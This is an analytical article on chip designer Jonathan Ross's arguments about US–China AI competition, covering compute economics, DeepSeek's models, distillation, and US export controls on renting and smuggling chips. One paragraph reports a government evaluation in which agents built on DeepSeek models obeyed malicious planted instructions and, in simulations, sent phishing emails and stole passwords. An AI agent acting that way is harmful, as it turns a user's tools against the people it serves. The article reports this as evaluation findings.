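# Jonathan Ross on the US–China AI race and American AI strategy

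## Ross, Groq and the claim that computing power is national power

Jonathan Ross is an American chip designer and entrepreneur who started the project behind Google's first AI chip and founded the chip company Groq in 2016. He led Groq until December 2025 and now works at Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. In podcasts and an op-ed about the US–China AI race during 2025, he argued that whichever country supplies the world's computing power will control AI. He thought US limits on chip sales to China were sound but had a large gap, and he wanted the United States to sell complete AI systems to its allies before China does.

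The industry calls this computing power "compute". It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use it for training, which creates an AI model, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time someone uses it, for example to answer a question or write code. The general AI chip, the GPU, does both, and Nvidia sells most of them. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), does only inference. The US government treats the most advanced AI chips as strategic goods and requires a licence to export them to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these export controls.

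### From Google's chip to Nvidia

Ross's belief that compute is the scarce resource dates from his time at Google. He recalls in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2024) that in 2012 the company's speech team had trained a model that transcribed speech better than people do, but Google could not afford to run it. The engineer Jeff Dean presented both findings to the leadership. Deploying the model would have meant doubling or tripling Google's data centres, at a cost of $20 billion to $40 billion, for speech recognition alone. Ross told Turc (2026), in *An endless demand for compute*, that Google offered the feature only on its Nexus phones. Meanwhile, he had begun work on faster hardware as a "20% project", Google's name for work that engineers choose for themselves. The project became the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Some interviewers call Ross its inventor; according to his World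 Economic Forum biography, he designed and implemented the core elements of the first generation.

Ross says that teams at Google repeatedly used all their compute for training while developing a model, then needed ten or twenty times as much for inference once the model worked and went to users. That left training at 5–10% of the total. Ross called this a "success disaster", and in 2024 he predicted that the whole AI market would end up with the same split.

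Groq was a bet on that prediction. A chip has to read the model's parameters to produce each piece of output. A GPU fetches them from separate high-bandwidth memory, while Groq's LPU keeps them in faster memory on the chip. That memory is small, so Groq had to spread one model over hundreds of chips, but the answers came back sooner. With this design, Groq also didn't have to compete for high-bandwidth memory. Ross said in 2024 that Nvidia had already bought most of it.

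This gave him something to sell to countries facing long waits for GPUs. In July 2025, Ross said that Saudi customers had waited more than a year for GPU orders before turning to Groq, and he compared a country without compute to one without electricity (TBPN Digest, 2025). By that September, Groq had raised over $3 billion and reached a valuation of nearly $7 billion, according to 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025). Ross urged Washington to care about other countries' capacity to run AI models and to help American firms supply it. Groq, where he was chief executive, sold inference and stood to gain from these policies.

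On Christmas Eve 2025 Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, including Ross (Goldman, 2026, *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*). Ross told the podcaster David Senra that Groq had asked to buy about 100,000 GPUs to run alongside its LPUs (Senra, 2026, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*). On a call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested offering the combination to all of Nvidia's customers instead, and the money arrived about three weeks later. Ross, whose title is chief software architect, started work on 25 December.

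In September 2025, Ross said Groq could produce "nearly unlimited quantities" of compute, according to a machine-made summary of 20VC's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025). Six months later, after the move, he said at an Nvidia conference that Groq "didn't have the throughput" to serve the customers who wanted it and could not run anything large (*Jonathan Ross on AI Chips*, 2026). It is hardly scandalous for a chief executive to talk up supply, but his forecasts about who can supply the world with compute came from someone with a product to sell, so they need outside evidence.

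### The argument of the op-ed

Most of Ross's remarks on China date from 2025, and little that he said about it in 2023 or 2024 seems to be on record. He does not mention China in his half-hour talk of April 2024, which covers chip design, memory supply and a deal with the digital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. That same month Groq announced a computing centre in Norway for "NATO-allied countries" among others, in a release that CDO Magazine (2024) carried as *Groq and Earth Wind & Power to Build AI Compute Center*. The phrase comes from the company and is not a quotation from Ross. An early example of his 2025 remarks is 20VC's *Jonathan Ross: Deepseek Special* (2025), a podcast episode of 29 January about the Chinese model R1.

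Ross (2025) made the case at greatest length in *The new arms race is for compute*, an op-ed that Fox News published on 17 October. He argues that power has always come from controlling the essential resource of the day, which was steel, then oil, then data, and is now compute. Most governments, he writes, are not trying to spend billions on training new models, but they need to run models for services such as city services in India or health care in Africa, and they lack the means. He says, without giving a source, that fewer than 40 countries have data centres specialised for AI and more than 150 have none. According to Ross, state-backed rivals are building complete systems of their own, with financing that poorer governments find hard to refuse. He writes that "the countries that control compute will control AI", and argues that somebody will fill the gap and set the terms on which AI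 spreads.

The middle step of Ross's argument, that most countries need inference and not training, also serves Groq's commercial interests, and Ross mentions Groq only in his author's note. The claim is still probably right. Few countries could afford to train a leading model, and fewer need to, because developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough compute can download and run.

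The last step is weaker, because "control" can mean either operating the servers or controlling their supply. A country that buys American servers, installs them at home and runs an open-weight model on them has the first kind of control. The seller cannot read its data or switch the servers off at will, but still has a say over spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. If the country instead rents inference from a data centre abroad, the provider can cut it off in an afternoon. Ross wants America to ship servers overseas, which gives buyers the first kind of control, so his slogan has to be about supply. Control of supply does give America influence, but it is slower and weaker than the slogan suggests, and Ross does not say how it would lead to "rules of openness and fairness" in the buyer's country.

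### Energy, and why cheaper compute does not settle the matter

Ross had used the line about control a few weeks earlier on the podcast 20VC, where he added that "you cannot have compute without energy." Both Founderboat's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025) and Global Advisors' *The countries that control compute will control AI* (2025) quote him. According to *The Geopolitics of AI*, he then warned that Europe will become a "tourist economy" where people come to look at old buildings unless it quickly builds renewable or nuclear power plants.

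The condition is sound. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and judges that access to power and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. But the condition complicates Ross's advice. America can ship servers to an ally but not the electricity to run them, so a country short of power gains little from the offer until it builds more generating capacity. Otherwise it must rent inference from abroad, which would leave it more dependent.

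Another objection is that compute may stop being scarce. If engineers keep finding ways to run models on fewer chips, a country with few chips might do well. Ross's answer is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. 20VC's *Deepseek Special* covered the paradox in January 2025, when a cheap Chinese model had investors wondering whether the world needed so many chips. Ross says that each decade the cost of compute falls 1,000-fold and people buy 100,000 times as much, so they spend 100 times as much in total.

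Ross's figures are consistent, since 100,000 divided by 1,000 is 100. Spread evenly over ten years, they mean that each year the price halves, the quantity bought roughly triples, and spending rises by nearly 60%. Economists would call this a price elasticity of demand of about 1.7, meaning that each 1% fall in price goes with a rise of about 1.7% in the quantity bought. When elasticity is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. But the decades Ross has in mind also brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. People bought more compute both because it was cheaper and because there was more to do with it, and his ratio doesn't separate the two effects.

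Recent figures support his view, with the same caveat. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token, the small unit of text AI firms bill by, had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But models also improved a good deal over that time, which would have raised spending even if prices had not fallen. The research group Epoch AI also concluded that more efficient algorithms probably lead firms to spend more on compute. Ross has kept his view since joining Nvidia, and in June 2026 he predicted "endless demand for compute".

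Even if Ross is right about all this, the objection is only partly answered. The Jevons paradox concerns total demand, so it explains why the leading firms will keep wanting every chip they can get, and therefore why a lead in compute keeps its value. But the same fall in cost also lets a country with few chips run today's models next year for half the money. Whether that country is in trouble depends on whether it needs the best AI available or merely good AI, which the Jevons paradox does not help determine.

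### The economic figures

Ross supports his opening claim, that compute is becoming the foundation of growth, with two figures. He cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that data-centre spending could raise US GDP by up to 0.2% over two years, and a statement in *The Economist* that AI investment accounted for 40% of America's GDP growth over the past year. He presents the figures together as though they were consistent, but in an economy growing by 2% a year, 40% of growth would be 0.8% of GDP, four times the J.P. Morgan figure.

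The most likely explanation is imports. When an American firm buys $100 of servers from abroad, the national accounts record $100 of investment and subtract $100 of imports, so GDP does not change. Counting only the investment makes AI appear to account for a huge share of growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software came to 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against taking that figure at face value, because without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere in the economy.

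A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, worked through the problem using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of this went on imports, leaving about 0.3%, and found that GDP was higher by roughly the same amount. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the increase in GDP to 0.6%. Furman says that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". He also leaves out any gains in productivity, which Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge to be small so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper.

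Estevao (2026) puts AI's contribution higher, arguing in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, published by the International Monetary Fund, that US GDP "would have been markedly weaker" without it. But he points to fast growth in equipment and software investment, which is again a gross measure. Furman's figure deserves more weight as an estimate of how much richer the build-out has made America. Ross's J.P. Morgan number compares well with it and is, if anything, a little low, while the 40% figure is a poor guide to what the country gained.

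### Whether compute is like oil

None of this refutes the claim about power, since a resource can matter strategically while adding little to GDP. The import figures are a stronger objection to the comparison with oil. Ross describes the American system as built on "Semiconductors and servers made and assembled in the U.S.", but Furman puts the imported share of computers for the build-out at close to 90%.

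A chip embargo takes effect more slowly than an oil embargo. Oil can be burned only once, so a country cut off from it suffers within weeks, though oil in storage keeps its value for decades. A country cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones. In the 20VC summary, Ross says that once a chip has earned back its purchase price, it is worth running for as long as it brings in more than its running costs. But the country falls behind in the race as newer chips replace older ones elsewhere. The industry writes chips off over three to five years, and Ross thinks firms should replace them after one. If the price of compute halves every year, as his own figures imply, money spent on chips three years ago bought about an eighth of what it would buy today, so a country can't keep up by stockpiling them. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is IT equipment, by Van Nieuwerburgh's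 estimate, so most of the investment goes into the part that ages fastest.

That makes a supplier of compute seem less like an oil exporter than an airliner manufacturer, whose customers can keep flying the planes they have but must come back for parts and new models. This suits Ross's purposes reasonably well, because the supplier can influence its customers for as long as they need to return.

The harder problem is that the United States, unlike an oil power with oil under its own soil, depends on other countries for its AI chips. American companies design the leading ones, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, still mostly in Taiwan, and much of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. Export controls have force because the United States can refuse to let its designs go to China. But it cannot yet make enough chips at home to supply itself, let alone the 150 countries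 in Ross's op-ed, and a blockade of Taiwan would also stop new chips from reaching American data centres.

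## DeepSeek's R1: how Ross read China's position

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, released R1, a model close to the best American ones. This seemed to be evidence against Ross, because a country with less compute had nearly caught up. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Kevin Xu, a technology investor interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, compared it to a university research lab, with its own data centre, funding from the hedge fund and no pressure to make money. It released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and Xu says the West took a week to grasp what it meant.

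R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach four months earlier with o1, whose results improved when it had more time, and so more compute, for each answer. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, DeepSeek was the first competitor to produce something comparable. DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model under the MIT licence, as Sinofsky and Casado noted in *DeepSeek* (2025), so anyone could change it and build products on it.

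Investors reacted mostly to the price. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, a figure that left out hardware, salaries and failed experiments and that people soon misquoted as the cost of R1. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts compares it with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. US technology shares lost $1 trillion in value in a single day. Roberts attributes the panic to fears that good models needed less compute than investors had assumed and that American firms faced stronger Chinese competition. In *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported similar unease among the venture capitalists who had funded the American labs.

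### What Ross said in January

In the 20VC episode of 29 January, Ross called the release "Sputnik 2.0", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed America in 1957. He said the price of about $6 million covered only training, and that DeepSeek had spent more than that on distilling OpenAI's model.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. One Cerebral's *Is Deepseek a Weapon?*, a newsletter summary of the interview, compares this to a student learning from a tutor. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A model that starts from good examples makes better attempts, which can then serve as training data. If Ross is right, the $6 million covers only the cost of building on a stronger model that another developer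 had already paid to create.

DeepSeek disputes at least some of this. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately include such material. The statement covers only the base model, whereas developers usually distil later, when they teach a base model how to answer. Ross's claim therefore remains plausible but unproven.

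Some of the saving came from DeepSeek's own engineering. V3 and R1 use a design called a mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into smaller blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic as a model one-eighteenth the size. The chips must still hold all 671 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts. This makes the design cheap to train and to run for many users at once, but wasteful for a few. Roberts adds that Western companies had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques and could now copy the rest, using more compute.

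Ross also worried that data from DeepSeek's users would reach the Chinese state and that the model filtered its answers. He said it would not discuss Tiananmen Square but gave a detailed case against banning TikTok in the United States. The worry about data applies to DeepSeek's own app and servers, since a company that runs R1 on its own machines need not send anything to China. Slanted answers are harder to avoid because training can build them into the model.

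The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found support for Ross's second worry. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found a danger that Ross's two worries leave out and that hosting the model domestically does not prevent. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

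### What DeepSeek's models cost to run

By September 2025 Ross was stressing China's weakness. The official agenda for his next 20VC interview lists, as one topic, why China trails the United States in AI and why DeepSeek costs more to run. *#16 TPU 之父、Groq 創辦人 Jonathan Ross 的 AI 預言*, a Chinese-language essay by antonyreading, gives a fuller account, but it mixes Ross's points with antonyreading's own readings, so its details are less certain than the agenda item. According to the essay, Ross says that people confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of running it, and that Chinese models may cost many times as much to run as efficient American ones.

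This can be true even when the Chinese model has the lower price per token, because customers want finished tasks and models differ in how many tokens they use to finish one. The example below uses the 2026 list prices of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but the token counts and success rates are invented.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
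| Price per million tokens written | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Tokens read per attempt | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens written per attempt | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 5.6 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 80% | 90% |
| Cost per finished task | 7.0 cents | 5.2 cents |

DeepSeek charges 23% less per output token than its rival, but in this example completing the task with it costs 35% more. Most of a reasoning model's output tokens are intermediate reasoning, which the customer pays for and may never read. DeepSeek loses its price advantage here once its output is about a quarter longer than its rival's.

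CAISI's evaluation, published the day after the interview, supported Ross on the direction of the cost difference but not on its size. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek therefore cost about 54% more, which is far less than "many times" more. The evaluation also left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out.

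CAISI measured what users pay, while Ross was talking about what the models cost to run. Prices and costs can differ a good deal, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers or charge well above cost. Xu guessed that DeepSeek priced its service at or slightly above cost. If American firms were charging less than their costs, the comparison would make their models look cheaper to run than they are.

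That result no longer held the following spring, when CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so failed attempts did not count against either. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had greeted the 2025 results by announcing that "American AI dominates". CAISI's willingness to publish a less welcome finding makes both evaluations easier to trust. Ross's claim about running costs was broadly right when he made it but mostly out of date seven months later.

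### How far behind China is

According to antonyreading, Ross divided the race into a "home game" and an "away game". At home, where each country deploys AI for its own use, he put China perhaps a few months to a year behind. Abroad, where they compete for customers in places such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, he gave America a lead of two to three years, because its more efficient chips make the whole system cheaper and more attractive. The terms are probably Ross's own, since *Advancing the American AI Stack*, an unsigned Groq paper, also uses "away game".

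The home estimate has held up well. In 2025 CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. In 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The newest American model in that test, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, against 800 for V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

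DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On a competition mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not to questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it had the results, so its estimate of eight months is the better one. The same caution applies to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), which credits another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with beating GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "several standard evaluations".

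The away game looks different if one counts models. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than CAISI's American open-weight baseline drew in its first month, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Downloads are a crude measure, since one copy might serve a million people or sit unused on a disk. Still, it is hard to see a lead of two or three years in these numbers.

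Ross could reply that he meant the whole system, chips included. A bank in Jakarta that runs DeepSeek on Nvidia hardware uses a Chinese model but still buys American compute. CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia chips. If compute is what counts, as Ross believes, China can win users for its models abroad while America keeps the stronger position. But that defence works only while Chinese models run well on American chips and buyers have no good Chinese chips to buy instead.

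### "Sputnik" and "behind"

Taken literally, "Sputnik 2.0" does not fit a country that is behind, because the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before America could. Roberts argues that R1 was not a Sputnik-like turning point, because it did not surpass American capabilities and DeepSeek's founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Congress much the same, putting DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia chips and American research and gave its models away, whereas Soviet engineers built Sputnik with Soviet technology and kept it closed.

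The eight-month gap in Fist's testimony came from comparing V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 followed o1 by less than eight months, so someone watching only reasoning models in January 2025 had more reason for alarm. But a year later CAISI, using a different method, also estimated the gap at eight months, which would be surprising if China had been catching up quickly.

Ross's two positions are consistent if by "Sputnik" he meant a shock that moves a country to act, as the satellite moved America to found NASA. If he meant that China had pulled ahead, that conflicts with his own account of R1. A lab that trains its model on OpenAI's answers needs OpenAI to build a model first. Reinforcement learning may take the lab's model somewhat past OpenAI's, but distillation is mainly a way of catching up.

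Roberts describes two developments that would deserve the name. One is a breakthrough in another kind of AI, such as the brain-inspired systems that Chinese scientists are exploring while American firms concentrate on scale. The other would come more slowly, if Chinese companies put cheap, good models to work across the economy until the productivity gains became obvious. The second is closer to what worried Ross in 2025, since he cared less about who had the smartest model than about who would run AI for the rest of the world.

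### Whether America should open its models

In January, Ross advised OpenAI to respond to DeepSeek by opening its own models, because "Open always wins." He argued that models were becoming interchangeable and that openness would help OpenAI keep its users. By September, according to antonyreading, he was suggesting that Anthropic release its previous generation of models to counter the Chinese ones.

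This is odd advice from someone who wants to preserve an American lead and thinks DeepSeek succeeded by copying. Distilling a closed model takes effort and recovers only part of its ability, whereas publishing the parameters gives away the whole model. The objection evidently came up in September, because a machine-made summary of the 20VC interview includes part of a question about letting China distil open models, followed by the remark that "The model itself is not a clear advantage". The summary does not identify the speakers, but the remark matches antonyreading's account of Ross's view that a company's real protection is its brand and the products built around its models.

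If America's lead lies in compute, giving models away does the country little harm and may sell more American chips. This position is coherent, but it greatly weakens Ross's complaint about distillation. DeepSeek may have wronged OpenAI by copying its model, but on this view the United States lost little.

The effect of publishing a model depends a good deal on its age. In April 2026 DeepSeek already had a model about as capable as GPT-5, so publishing GPT-5 then would have added little to what Chinese labs could do, whereas publishing GPT-5.5 would have closed the gap immediately. Ross's September advice to release the previous generation is therefore much easier to reconcile with an American lead than his January advice, which had no such limit.

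The cautious version is reasonable. Fist warned that large organisations take a long time to approve new software, so the first open model they adopt may stay for years, and he proposed federal prizes for American open models. But "always" is too strong. By Fist's figures, people used DeepSeek's free chatbot over 800 million times in March 2025, and ChatGPT, which is built on closed models, 5 billion times. By that September OpenAI also had an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's downloads were still climbing. Groq also stood to gain from the advice, since it could sell inference only on models whose parameters it could obtain, and each openly released American model gave it another to offer.

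## Renting restricted chips: Ross on export controls

People also asked how a Chinese company had obtained enough advanced chips to build R1. In the January 2025 interview, 20VC's host asked Ross whether to doubt DeepSeek's claim that it had made little use of H100s, Nvidia chips that American firms may not sell to China without a licence. The host also asked whether the investor Josh Kushner was right to suspect a breach of US export law. Ross replied that Chinese firms did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent them from a cloud provider with a credit card.

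Ross called export controls good and wanted the government to close the remaining gaps in them. But he compared them to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s and the German army went around in 1940. Groq had the same problem on a small scale because it sold inference over the internet. Ross said the company blocked Chinese internet addresses but conceded that this achieved little. A user in Shanghai can connect through a server in another country, and Groq then sees only that server's address.

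### Why renting was legal

US export rules traditionally covered goods, software and technical information that left the country. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s and rented them to a developer in Shanghai. Exporting the chips to Malaysia required no licence. The developer sent over its code and data and got back a trained model, but the chips never entered China.

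The rules were different if the developer wanted to own the chips. Since November 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips will be used elsewhere. The Trump administration created some doubt about this requirement in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still stood, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips in Malaysia, but could not buy them for its own data centre there unless the supplier had a licence.

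### Washington's response

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had still not become law that December. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article published that month by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming measures.

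Also in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell chips to China outright. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and for chips of similar or lower performance. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips first. The buyer must screen remote users, and the licence application must list any from China, Russia and six other countries.

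BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Ross had described this gap nearly 22 months earlier.

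The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not redefine renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when a data centre reassigns its existing chips to such customers.

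"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 of these chips, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

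DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a company can do below that limit. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million training cost by pricing 2.8 million chip-hours at a rental rate of $2 each. The chips were a version of the H100 made for China, with the same arithmetic speed. A company renting 750 of them could do the same work in just over five months. The limit would not have prevented V3, but it is an obstacle to matching leading developers, who now train on far larger clusters.

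The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to American-headquartered companies there are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Ross wanted America to outsell China in markets including Brazil and Indonesia, but the kind of tighter controls he asked for can slow those exports.

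Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Even so, companies have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which suggests much of their business depended on renting to China.

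### What the rule leaves open

The table shows when a supplier needs a US licence to provide H100s for a Chinese company's use.

| How the Chinese company uses the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| In its own data centre in China | Licence | Licence |
| In its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Rents 5,000 from a Malaysian company | No licence | Licence |
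| Rents 500 from a French company | No licence | No licence |
| In its own data centre in the United States | No licence | No licence |

Ross's example remains legal in most cases. At $2 an hour each, 760 chips cost about $36,000 a day, which few people would charge to a credit card. A larger customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres. This would work well enough for inference, because each site can run its own copy of a model, but badly for training, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

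The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Many of the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so how well the exemption works will depend on how well BIS checks what operators do with them.

The largest gap may be in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres there and use them from abroad. Rules on exports and transfers abroad do not cover the chips in these data centres, because the chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because it deals with access to chips rather than their movement.

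The rule is less clear about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about their legality "significant but contestable". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had said in its May guidance that bona fide data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their existing activities.

### How much smuggling there was

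Ross was right about renting, but smuggling was already a large business when he said that Chinese firms didn't need to smuggle chips. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen reports that industry sources told him large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, who provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

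Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China vary widely because people try to hide the trade. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips.

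Epoch AI's researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First, they added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

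The closeness of the two results is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are discovered, a range based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but that count does not prove where the rest went.

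Nanos and colleagues write in SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for just over a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and SemiAnalysis published its figure nearly a year after the end of the period Epoch AI's estimate covers. Much of the underlying data is available only to SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers.

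Public trade figures also suggest this. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so servers that travel through a third country can explain the gap. Many of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but those reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

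Ross said Chinese firms did not need to smuggle chips, which does not mean that none did. But smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if renting met all their needs. A company that rents chips has to send its data abroad and depends on a foreign provider, which can end the contract. Companies on US sanctions lists could not legally rent. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips, so it does not show whether renting or smuggling gave China more compute.

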